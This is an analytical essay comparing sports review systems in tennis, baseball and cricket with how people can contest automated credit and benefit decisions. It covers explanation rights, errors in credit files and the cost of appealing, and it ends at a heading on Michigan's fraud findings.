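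The researchers then built a model of a tennis match to estimate how much the challenges helped players. Players' actual challenges raised their chance of winning the match by an average of 1.55 percentage points, 97% of the gain from the best possible strategy. The same number of challenges spread at random over close calls would have achieved 75% of that maximum. Under other assumptions about how often calls are doubtful and how likely they are to be wrong, players achieved between 89% and almost 100% of the maximum. Under every set of assumptions, they challenged less than the best strategy would have.

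One likely reason is embarrassment. A BBC analyst recalled the crowd sniggering when Marat Safin challenged a serve that had landed almost 40 cm inside the line. The rule leaves out embarrassment. Under it, a player should behave the same way if *G* and *L* both double, because the break-even probability stays the same. But if failed challenges are also embarrassing, a player will be more willing to risk one when more is at stake. Abramitzky and colleagues found signs that players challenged more in later sets, although the differences could have been due to chance. Baseball teams challenged more in the 2026 playoffs than in the regular season, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters also won a larger share of their challenges in the playoffs, so they weren't simply making riskier ones.

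The 97% is compatible with the finding by Almog and colleagues that players corrected only about 28% of officials' mistakes near the lines. The 28% is a share of all recorded mistakes, while the 97% compares players with an ideal strategist who has the same imperfect eyesight and so cannot contest errors that go unnoticed.

A rough calculation suggests that the 97% leaves out most of the officials' mistakes. The tennis model assumes that 2% of points have a doubtful call and that a review would overturn about 30% of those calls, which gives about one correctable call in every 170 points. Hawk-Eye recorded about three mistakes per match, or one in every 50 points. Players therefore used their challenges well on the mistakes they noticed, but didn't notice most of them. The 97% also weights each correction by its effect on the match, so a player who misses several unimportant errors loses little.

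### How often the limit stops a challenge

Players keep a challenge when it succeeds, so the rules limit only the number of failed challenges. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculated what players would achieve if they knew the exact location of every pitch. Such players would challenge every harmful error and never fail, so they would recover all of the available runs with a single challenge per team.

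For everyone else, the effect of the limit depends on accuracy. If each challenge succeeds with probability *s*, a player allowed *n* failures wins an average of *n* × *s* / (1 − *s*) challenges before running out, if the game lasts long enough. With two allowed failures, that is about 1.2 successful challenges at tennis's 38% success rate, 2.3 at baseball's 54%, and 18 at 90%. Better information can therefore help more than extra challenges. Raising the success rate from 54% to 70% doubles the number of successful challenges, the same effect as doubling the number of allowed failures.

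Baseball Reference recorded 536 failed last challenges in the first nine innings of games up to mid-June 2026, which means teams ran out of challenges in about 25% of their games. More than half of these failures came in the eighth or ninth inning. If each came halfway through its inning, teams had no challenges left for about 7% of the first nine innings. Most uncorrected errors must therefore have occurred while the team could still have challenged.

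Tennis players ran out of challenges less often. In Abramitzky and colleagues' sample, 219 challenges failed and left the player with none for the rest of the set. Both players get an allowance in each set, and a match has at least two sets, so players used up roughly one allowance in ten. They also tended to reach their last challenge late in the set. When they used it, they could expect about 18 more points in the set, compared with about 31 when they challenged with more than one left.

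Running out of challenges matters only if a correctable error follows. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* simulated sets with three challenges per player, assuming that each player challenges once every 60 points and wins 30% of the time. A player ran out and was then unable to correct a wrong call about once in 320 sets. This reduced the player's chance of winning the set by an average of 12.4 percentage points, so a player would lose about one set in 2,600 because of running out. When the simulated players challenged almost twice as often and won 40% of the time, they were unable to correct a wrong call about once in 54 sets. The article concludes that three challenges are enough. That is fair for players who challenge as rarely as professionals do, but the article doesn't establish whether professionals would challenge more often if they were allowed more challenges.

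Lee and colleagues compared teams with one and two challenges left on calls that ABS was about equally likely to overturn. They estimated that likelihood using only information a player could have had at the time. The number of challenges left made little difference for most calls. Teams with two left challenged somewhat more often only when an overturn was likely, and even then the difference was small compared with the effect of the likelihood itself.

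Baseball Reference's success rates are consistent with a modest effect of this kind and a larger effect from the stage of the game. Teams with two challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth, as expected under the rule if teams became less cautious near the end. In the ninth, teams with only one left were more selective and won 46%. But these are raw rates, and the calls and game situations may also have differed.

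So neither running out of challenges nor saving the last one seems to explain most of the errors that baseball players leave uncorrected. A third challenge would probably correct some more, mainly in games where a team had failed twice, but a large improvement would require players to recognise more errors or to challenge on weaker suspicions. A much larger allowance might encourage them to challenge on weaker suspicions. Comparing players who have one challenge left with those who have two can't show whether it would, because a player with two left may also be saving them.

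### Renewal and retention

Allowances differ in when they renew as well as in size.

| Competition | Failed challenges allowed | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, standard from 2008 | Three per player | Every set, usually with one more in a tiebreak |
| Major League Baseball, 2026 | Two per team | One for each extra inning the team begins with none |
| T20 cricket, 2026 World Cup | Two per team | Every innings |
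| Test cricket | Three per team | Every innings |

Frequent renewal limits the damage from early mistakes. A tennis player who fails three times at the start of a set gets more challenges in the next set, but a baseball team that fails twice in the first inning may have to play eight more without a challenge. The drawback of renewal is that unused challenges disappear. In principle, nine challenges for a three-set match would be at least as good for a player as three per set, because the player could still use three in each, or use more in one set if most of the bad calls came there. But a player who misjudged the first set would have fewer for the deciding one, and players would have to plan across a match of uncertain length.

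Players also have less reason to save challenges when renewal is near. At the end of a tennis set, losing a challenge has almost no effect on later play, so the player may as well contest any doubtful call. Similarly, under baseball's extra-inning rule, a team with one challenge left has little reason to save it when a tied game is about to enter an extra inning, since it will begin that inning with one either way.

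Test cricket's old top-up after 80 overs created the same incentive in the middle of an innings, because a captain with reviews left in the 79th over could gamble on one at little cost. Since 2017 captains have had to make their reviews last for the whole innings, but keeping the review after an "umpire's call" makes each one less risky. If *m* is the probability of that result, a review fails at a cost with probability 1 − *q* − *m*, and the rule becomes

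*qG* > (1 − *q* − *m*)*L*

In cricket, a team keeps its review if the result is umpire's call. Suppose the gain from a successful review equals the future loss from using up a review. Without this rule, a captain would need more than a 50% chance of success to justify a review. With it, if the chance of an umpire's call is 20%, any chance of success above 40% is enough. The rule is useful because it stops penalising teams for misjudging decisions that even the tracking system treats as marginal.

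In 2020 cricket added an extra review to compensate for less experienced umpires, matching the allowance to the number of errors it expected. An agency introducing new software could do the same by making appeals easier until it knows how often the software is wrong. The extra review doubled the allowance in T20 internationals, so a T20 captain, who has at most 20 overs to cover, can now be much less selective than a Test captain, whose three reviews may have to last for well over 100 overs. Because the umpires changed at the same time as the number of reviews, simply comparing success rates before and after 2020 cannot isolate the effect of the extra review.

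Triple-A baseball, the level just below the major leagues, offered a more direct comparison in 2024. The International League reduced its allowance from three failed challenges per team to two, while the Pacific Coast League kept three (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training*, 2024). The change was meant to reduce the number of games with many challenges (MLB's website, *Triple-A to employ challenge system over full ABS for rest of season*, 2024). MLB had found that 40% of Triple-A games had more than six, according to Bleacher Report. A reporter who watched five games under the new limit thought that losing the third challenge made a big difference (Sox Machine, *minor league challenge system requires different kind of plate discipline*, 2024). That is one person's impression, but the major leagues also adopted a limit of two.

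All of these sports let players keep a challenge that succeeds. If successful challenges were used up too, a player would lose *L* whatever the result, so *qG* would have to exceed *L* and the break-even probability would rise to *L* / *G*. With Lowe's figures that is more than 100%, so Lowe should not have challenged even if certain of winning. The value of *L* would change under this rule, but players would still have to leave small errors uncorrected to save challenges for large ones. The rule would also punish teams for officials' mistakes, because a team with two challenges could correct only two of three clear errors.

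### Whether to have a limit at all

The strongest practical reason for a limit is that if challenges were unlimited and carried no penalty, the break-even probability would be zero. Players would have a reason to contest any call with some chance of being wrong. Baseball games average about 146 called pitches, and at 15 seconds each, challenging all of them would add about 36 minutes to a game. Players would not go that far, if only because it would be embarrassing, but a limit gives even those who don't mind embarrassment a reason to hold back.

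Challenges add little delay under the present limit. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* put a challenge at 15 to 20 seconds, so the season's average of 4.35 challenges per game took about 65 to 87 seconds. The average game in April 2026 lasted 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2:36 to 2:39 in the three previous seasons. Most of that increase must have come from something other than challenges, and CBS Sports noted that batters were swinging less often.

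Delay alone does not justify baseball's limit, because ABS could call every pitch and send the result straight to the umpire, correcting nearly all the errors without any challenges. But in a 2024 MLB survey, only 8% of players and coaches preferred full automation, while 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred umpires alone, according to Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges and 23% full automation. The limit therefore also keeps the umpire in charge of most calls, and Wang and colleagues count the strategy it creates among the reasons for the design. These reasons for leaving errors uncorrected do not apply to an agency deciding whether a family receives the benefits it needs to pay its rent.

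An article in the statistics magazine Significance argues that this kind of strategy has no place in tennis. The better tennis player should win a match, but a limit also rewards luck and skill at managing challenges. The limit is also unfair because a player who often hits close to the lines will face more doubtful calls than an opponent who plays safely, but both get three challenges. Letting players keep successful challenges reduces this unfairness but does not remove it, because more doubtful calls also mean more chances to be wrong.

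A fixed number of appeals would be unfair to people who receive many decisions. If an agency allowed every claimant two failed appeals a year, a claimant whose income the software reassesses monthly would have to ration them over twelve decisions, while a claimant with one annual decision could not reach the limit.

The same allowance can also be worth much more to some people than to others. In the model that Abramitzky and colleagues used, having challenges raised a player's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points in an even match, but by only about 0.1 for a heavy underdog, who would rarely win even with one more point. Nadimpalli and Hasenbein (2013), in *When to challenge a call in tennis*, found situations in which very weak or very strong players do better not to challenge.

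The Significance article proposes a compromise in which players keep the ordinary limit but can also challenge on any sufficiently important point without risking their allowance. For example, at two sets all, 5–5 in games and 30–30 in points, the server's chance of winning the match is 60.3% after winning the next point and 37.3% after losing it. A wrong call there could decide the match, so a failed challenge would not reduce the player's allowance.

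The proposal would change little for a player with challenges left, because the break-even probability is already low when *G* is large. It would mainly help players who had run out, which rarely happens in tennis. It might do more in baseball, where teams run out in about a quarter of their games. For example, free challenges on 3-2 counts with runners on base would have covered Marte's called third strike but kept the ordinary limit for calls like Lowe's.

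## Deciding who may challenge and what they are told

More challenges are of little use to someone who cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one. In baseball, the catcher, batter and pitcher can all challenge a call, but each sees the pitch from a different place. In the 2026 regular season, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, according to the Associated Press.

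### What players can see

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most teams discourage pitchers from challenging because catchers have a better view of the strike zone. In *Rays get first taste of ABS system during live BP session* (2026), the Tampa Bay pitcher Drew Rasmussen planned to leave nearly all challenges to the catcher, who is 60 feet closer and has caught far more pitches than Rasmussen has thrown. The catcher Hunter Feduccia added that it is hard to separate badly wanting a strike from knowing the pitch was one. Rasmussen thought a pitcher's challenge could occasionally be useful when the catcher is throwing to second base, because the catcher may be watching the runner and the pitcher may have a better idea of where the ball went.

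A success rate also depends on how choosy a player is, and it can vary by chance in small samples. Batters won 29 of their 51 challenges (57%) in the first 25 playoff games of 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*), but that is few enough challenges for chance to explain the rise. The table sets the season's success rates beside the challenge rates from Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier and a measure of players' error, both of which depend less on how choosy players are.

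| | Batting side | Fielding side |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges won, 2026 regular season | 49% | 59% (catchers), 40% (pitchers) |
| Wrong calls challenged, when wrong by one to three inches | 19–30% | 31–65% |
| Combined error in judging the pitch and acting on it | 2.90 inches | 1.82 inches |

Catchers win their challenges more often than batters do, and the fielding side also contests a larger share of the umpire's mistakes. This suggests that catchers are better at telling wrong calls from right ones, because being choosier alone would have made that share smaller.

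The last row comes from Pipping-Gamón and colleagues, who took calls within three inches of the zone's edge and measured how quickly challenges became more common as the calls got worse. They adjusted for the count, the score, the value of a correction and other circumstances. If players located every pitch perfectly and always applied the same cutoff, the chance of a challenge would jump from 0% to 100% at that cutoff. In practice it rises gradually, from 16% for a pitch 2.90 inches (a full ball's width) short of a batter's cutoff to 84% for one 2.90 inches beyond it. The figure combines poor eyesight with inconsistent decisions, so a batter who sees well but hesitates unpredictably looks the same in the records as one who sees badly.

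Lee and colleagues tested whether players' decisions to challenge depend on what they can observe or on where the pitch actually went. Players challenged 7,381 (5%) of the 146,725 calls in the sample that a team could have challenged. The researchers predicted each call's chance of being overturned with two models. One used the pitch's exact position relative to the zone, which no player knows, and the other used only information available at the moment of decision. They trained both models on earlier months and used them to predict the next month's calls. The challenge rate varied by only about 6 percentage points across much of the middle range of the exact-position predictions, but by about 21 points across the corresponding range of the predictions based on observable information.

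This fits the idea that players miss errors because they lack information, but it doesn't prove it. Players let many calls stand even when the observable evidence strongly favoured an overturn. Some of what they can observe, such as the count, also affects how much a correction matters, so they may have been responding partly to the stakes. Lee and colleagues also caution that the two sides may think about challenging at different moments and gain different amounts from a reversal.

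A challenger can correct an official's mistakes even with less reliable eyesight. In *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis*, Mather (2008) estimated that players and line judges both locate a bounce with an uncertainty of less than 40 mm, and that line judges are more reliable. Players still corrected hundreds of mistakes in the Hawk-Eye data described earlier, presumably because players and line judges often misjudge different balls.

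Knowing which way officials tend to err would also help challengers. *In game of tennis, seeing isn't always believing* (2008) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that tennis officials are more likely to be wrong when they call a ball out than when they call it in. The researchers attributed this to a general bias in how people see moving objects, and suggested that players could exploit it. But Mather found no evidence of significant errors of that kind in the challenge records, so relying on the pattern would be risky for a player.

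Players with a similar view of the play use challenges very differently. Over the 15 tournaments in Mather's study, one top-ten player made 7 challenges and another made 52, according to the University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008). In *Win at All Costs or Lose Gracefully in High-Stakes Competition?* (2014), Anbarci, Lee and Ulker found that men and women challenged at similar rates, but in tiebreaks women were more likely to get a call reversed and men were much more likely to make an embarrassing challenge. Among baseball catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto had the highest success rate at 81%, compared with an average of 59%.

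Part of this skill can be learned. The Arizona catcher Gabriel Moreno now checks each batter's height, which sets the top and bottom of the strike zone, and watches where the ball crosses the zone, according to *As D-backs adjust to ABS, Moreno finds new edge behind plate*. In Korea, where the system calls every pitch, some teams have used numbered boards and hand signals to relay pitch locations from the dugout. American players get a ruling only on challenged pitches, and Lee and colleagues point out that this feedback is sparse and may be unrepresentative.

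MLB deliberately limits the advice players get on whether to challenge. During spring training in 2026, Milwaukee's coaches hung a green index card on the dugout rail whenever the situation favoured a challenge, until the league objected (*How a green index card honed Brewers' ABS approach ... before it couldn't*, 2026). The card showed only whether enough was at stake to justify the risk, not where the pitch had gone, but MLB forbids even this much help because it wants players to decide for themselves. A lender or a benefits agency has no comparable reason to stop people from getting help.

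### What a refused applicant needs to know

A batter who doubts a call has seen the pitch, but a rejected loan applicant has usually seen only the result. To recognise an error, the applicant needs to know whether software made or influenced the decision, what data it used, and which of those data counted against them.

Telling applicants that software was involved matters most in Europe, where its involvement gives them extra rights. Applicants everywhere need to see the data used, because they may be the only people who can tell at a glance that a car loan in the file belongs to someone else. But a credit file can contain dozens of entries, and an error in one is no reason to reverse the decision if the error had no effect on it. Applicants therefore also need to know which factors affected the decision.

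### Notices of refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This *adverse-action notice* must either give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant can request them within 60 days. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. However, it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

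If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the credit bureau, disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant about the rights to a free copy of the file and to dispute errors in it. An applicant who requests the file can therefore see most of the data. Neither law requires the lender to disclose that software made the decision.

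The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, used to publish guidance on how they apply to automated lending. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025), from the law firm Mitchell Sandler, summarises the circular as requiring lenders to give specific reasons even when they use machine learning. A 2023 circular warned lenders not to pick reasons from the official sample form unless they were the real ones.

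The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) also lists as withdrawn the 2023 circular and one on investigating disputed credit-file entries. The statutes and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and Mitchell Sandler saw nothing new in the 2022 circular's ideas. But lenders no longer have the agency's explanation of how those requirements apply to complex models.

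Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns notices of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. Applicants can therefore no longer use that test under the rule to contest a model's effect on a group, but they have the same right to reasons as before when looking for an error in their own case.

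### European rights to an explanation and a human

Huang and Grote note that Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to contest significant decisions that software makes alone, to obtain human intervention and to express their point of view. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have made these rights more useful to people who are refused credit.

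The first case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a loan that one company refused because of a score from another. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, gave the applicant the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the bureau would have no duty to disclose it.

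The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), arose when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

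The Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 adds rights specifically for borrowers. Member states had until November 20, 2025 to adopt implementing laws and must apply them from November 20, 2026. Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express their point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application based on such an assessment must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

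If the refusal was based on a credit database, the lender must also identify the database and give the categories of data it considered. A category such as "existing loans" will not show the applicant which loan record is wrong, so the applicant still needs to request the actual data under the GDPR.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to contest the result. Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies may now let software alone make most significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about these decisions and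 let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

### One refusal explained in seven ways

Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it on debts, or 30% of income. The applicant's credit file also includes a $600-a-month car loan that belongs to someone with a similar name. The lender's software therefore counts debt payments of $1,800, or 45% of income. Its limit is 40%, so it refuses the application. The table shows what the applicant could learn from seven possible explanations, all of which accurately describe what the software did.

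| Explanation | What the applicant can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | Nothing about the error |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income." | Something may be wrong, but the applicant doesn't know what the lender considers excessive |
| "Your debt payments are 45% of your income." | The figure is wrong, because the true one is 30% |
| "Your debts include a car loan of $600 a month." | The loan is someone else's |
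| "We would have accepted you if your debt payments were $1,600 a month or less." | Something is wrong, because they are already $1,200 |
| "We would have accepted you if your debt payments were $200 a month lower." | Nothing about the error; the applicant may try to reduce them to $1,000 |
| "We would have accepted you if you earned $4,500 a month." | Nothing about the error, because the applicant really does earn $4,000 |

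The second explanation uses wording from the sample form in Regulation B, so even a reason the law treats as specific can leave the applicant guessing. The last three are *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how the result would change if some of the data were different. Only one of them exposes the mistake, because it gives a specific figure for the item that is wrong and the applicant's true figure already meets it. A lender trying to be helpful might well choose one of the other two, since they look like practical advice.

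Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. They conclude that the bank should simply show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct and up to date. The bank could then fix any errors and run the application again. Checking the records would have caught the car loan but not a mistake in the bank's formula, so applicants should also see the calculated ratio.

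### Errors that counterfactuals expose and hide

Counterfactuals are more useful for detecting discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that the software would have accepted an otherwise identical person of another race, that alone may be enough to demand a review. But applicants are unlikely to receive this kind of explanation, because lenders and employers mostly use counterfactuals to advise people on what to change, and so leave out race, age and other characteristics they cannot change. Huang and Grote point out that applicants often need to know about these characteristics to contest a decision.

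Checking each characteristic separately isn't enough to rule out discrimination. In one example, the software would still reject the applicant if only their race were changed to white or only their gender to male, but would accept them if both were changed. Combinations therefore need testing too. With three characteristics that can each be changed in one way, there are 7 possibilities to test, including the single changes, and with ten there are 1,023.

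Sometimes an explanation is useful only to someone who knows other facts. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination complaint after employers rejected him because of personality tests. A counterfactual explanation could have shown that he would have got an interview with a better test score. To contest the rejection, he also had to connect the score to his disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the latter claim.

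The software may also have learned a pattern that is generally sound but does not apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If he is told "you would not be at high risk if you were not vegan", he can spot the flaw only if he knows how diet, iron, fatigue and his own condition are related.

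Since many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, a company can also choose the ones least likely to help an applicant contest it. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test their own hypothetical cases on the software. Queries would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Applicants would then have to ration their queries as well as their appeals. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of data.

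For errors in the record, the best first query often uses the applicant's true data. The applicant with the wrong car loan could ask whether the lender would accept someone with an income of $4,000, debt payments of $1,200 and everything else the same. A yes would show that the lender had based its refusal on different facts. The applicant needs only one query and no theory about what went wrong, but must know which facts the software considers.

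### Errors in credit files

Such errors are common enough to matter. For a 2012 report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), researchers helped 1,001 consumers check their files at the three national credit bureaus, whether or not they had recently applied for credit. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21% got at least one bureau to change the file after a dispute. The score changed for 13%, and for about 5% it rose enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans.

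These figures depend on what participants could recognise and what the bureaus would accept. About four in five people who disputed something got a change. But a bureau may remove an entry because nobody confirmed it in time, or keep a wrong entry because the company that supplied it insists it is right. A 2012 CFPB report found that bureaus referred about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied them.

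In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants who had at least one dispute that the bureaus had not resolved in their favour. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. A bureau's records would show only that these people had stopped disputing the entries, which could easily be mistaken for agreement.

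The FTC study also does not measure how many errors people correct on their own. Its participants had a free copy of each file, a reason to read it and someone to explain it. Most people with a wrong entry have none of these until a lender refuses them, and someone who gets a loan at a higher interest rate may never suspect an error.

### Advisers who see many cases

The participants' helpers did a job that catchers do in baseball. An adviser who has read hundreds of refusals knows which entries are often wrong, what a vague reason usually means and what to ask for next. An adviser may also notice that several clients have received the same odd refusal, which no client could notice alone. Huang and Grote recommend case workers for this reason. For example, a case worker who learned of Behm's medical history and job reports could have suggested asking how the personality test had affected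 the result.

Even experienced advocates may need technical experts to challenge evidence produced by software. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defenders' offices in the United States, which represent criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The interviews covered how they contest evidence from software such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. The interviewees relied heavily on experts to tell them what information to request, find possible flaws in the results and explain them in court. They struggled to find experts who were available and willing to help, and their offices often could not afford to hire their own.

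Advisers also need enough time for each case. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county public defenders' offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload, and a report that individual defenders in New Orleans had handled more than 19,000 minor cases a year, or about seven minutes per client. A benefits or credit adviser would barely have time to read the file in seven minutes. Advisers also improve with experience only if somebody tells them how their cases ended, whereas catchers learn at once whether a challenge was right.

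Some American credit repair companies, which charge consumers to get negative entries removed from their files, dispute accurate entries in the hope that nobody will verify them in time. Federal rules therefore let a company that supplied an entry ignore a dispute sent directly to it if it reasonably believes a credit repair company prepared the dispute. This saves work, but a consumer whose file contains a real error can lose the right to an investigation by using a credit repair company. Requiring every dispute to identify the entry and explain what is wrong with it would discourage many mass complaints without penalising people for getting help.

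## Setting what an appeal costs the person who brings it

In most benefit systems a claimant may contest every decision, but each appeal takes effort, money and nerve. The agency determines much of this burden when it designs its forms and decides how many stages an appeal must go through.

### When an appeal is worth the trouble

An appeal in welfare or credit is worth bringing if

*qB* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance of success, as in the sports rule, *B* is the value of winning, and *C* is the total burden of the appeal on the person, including stress. The break-even probability is therefore *C* / *B*. A player loses a challenge only if it fails, but a claimant bears *C* even after winning, because a successful appeal does not give back the day taken off work.

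Suppose an agency refuses two people a benefit worth $1,200, and each has a 60% chance of winning an appeal. One is a retired clerk and the other is a cleaner with two young children.

| | Retired clerk | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid time off work | $0 | $240 |
| Childcare and travel | $20 | $160 |
| Copies of medical records | $20 | $50 |
| What the person would pay to avoid the stress | $100 | $300 |
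| Total cost (*C*) | $140 | $750 |
| Expected gain (*qB*) | $720 | $720 |
| Break-even probability | 12% | 62.5% |

The clerk appeals. The cleaner has an equally strong case but does not appeal, because doing so would lose $30 on average. If the agency compensated winners for all their costs, the rule would take the same form as in sport, and the cleaner's break-even probability would fall to about 38%.

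The cleaner's position may be worse than the table shows. Of the $750, $450 is cash or lost pay, which the cleaner must find in advance while living without the benefit. Someone with $200 in the bank can't do that, even if the appeal is very likely to succeed.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide such burdens into learning about a programme, complying with its demands, and the stress and stigma of dealing with it. The first differs from the others because people who don't know they can appeal never consider their chances. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that American states using automated decisions had failed to tell people that a decision had been made or how to appeal it. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision struggled with the process, often because the platform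 gave no instructions.

### The case for charging a fee

Some economists think the cost of appealing can be useful. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let society use what the losing side knows about a decision. If most people who appeal have good cases, a higher tribunal can correct many errors while hearing few cases, which may be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully.

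The right fee or subsidy can produce that pattern. Suppose people whom the agency wrongly refused have an 80% chance of winning $1,200 on appeal, and people whom it rightly refused have a 20% chance. Their expected gains are $960 and $240. If an appeal costs everyone $40, both groups will appeal. A $300 fee raises the cost to $340, so only the wrongly refused still gain by appealing. If an appeal instead costs everyone $1,000, nobody appeals. A $300 subsidy lowers the cost to $700, and again only the wrongly refused gain by appealing. Shavell describes both the fee and the subsidy in the 1996 *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*.

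The argument holds only if people have a good idea whether the decision was wrong, are able to pay the fee, and face similar personal costs apart from it. If everyone is charged the same fee, the fee plus the lowest personal cost must exceed $240 to deter the rightly refused person who finds appealing easiest. The fee plus the highest personal cost must stay below $960, or the wrongly refused person who finds appealing hardest will give up. Both conditions can hold only if personal costs differ by less than $720, the gap between the two expected gains.

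The clerk's and the cleaner's costs differ by $610, so only a fee between $100 and $210 would deter bad cases without deterring good ones. If people are less sure of their cases, and the wrongly refused put their chances at 60% and the rightly refused at 40%, the difference in what an appeal is worth to the two groups shrinks to $240 and no fee works. Deterring a clerk with a bad case would take a fee of more than $340, while a cleaner with a good case would not appeal even if there were no fee. A vague refusal letter therefore weakens the case for a fee, because it leaves people with good and bad cases making similar guesses about their chances. Shavell's 1995 article has sections on differences among litigants and on their imperfect information.

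Edward Schwartz raised another objection in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. If a fee deterred every unjustified appeal, judges would know that every appeal they received was justified and could reverse each decision without reading the file. People with bad cases would then start appealing too. Shavell replied that appeal judges base their rulings on what happened at the trial. Civil procedure teachers he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the fact that someone had appealed as a reason for a ruling.

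Setting the fee is a more practical difficulty. Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) explains that people may appeal too often because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. A fee could correct this in principle, but Shavell sees "substantial impediments", partly because the authorities lack the information they would need.

In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to an employment tribunal, partly to deter weak claims. Claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen, but it did not, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck the fees down in 2017. These were first claims, not appeals, and changes in how many strong cases settled early could have affected the success rate. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that fees filter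 out weak claims.

### Who gives up when the process gets harder

An appeal process can also require time and effort. Economists call this kind of requirement an *ordeal*. In theory, it can direct help to the people who need it most, because only they will put up with a queue or a long form. The theory fails if the people in greatest need also find the ordeal hardest.

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using closures of local US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost theirs later, before and after each closure. Applications fell by 10% in the surrounding areas, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. The effects were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low previous earnings.

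Awards fell by a larger percentage than applications, which suggests that the people who gave up were more likely than average to qualify. Suppose an area used to produce 100 applications and 50 awards, and after the closure it produces 90 applications and 42 awards. If nothing else changed, the 10 people who gave up would have received 8 awards, a success rate of 80%, compared with 50% for all applicants before the closure. Some of the drop in awards may instead have come from people who still applied but made weaker applications without help. Either way, the closures kept out people who met the programme's standard.

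*Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, reports contrasting evidence from an experiment with 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no information or help enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without it, so the barriers to enrolling had been keeping out the less needy.

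Both studies concern applications, whereas an appeal system aims to correct wrong decisions. An ordeal that selects the neediest people does not necessarily bring the worst decisions to appeal, because someone with a slightly higher income may be just as entitled to the benefit, and refusing them is then just as wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

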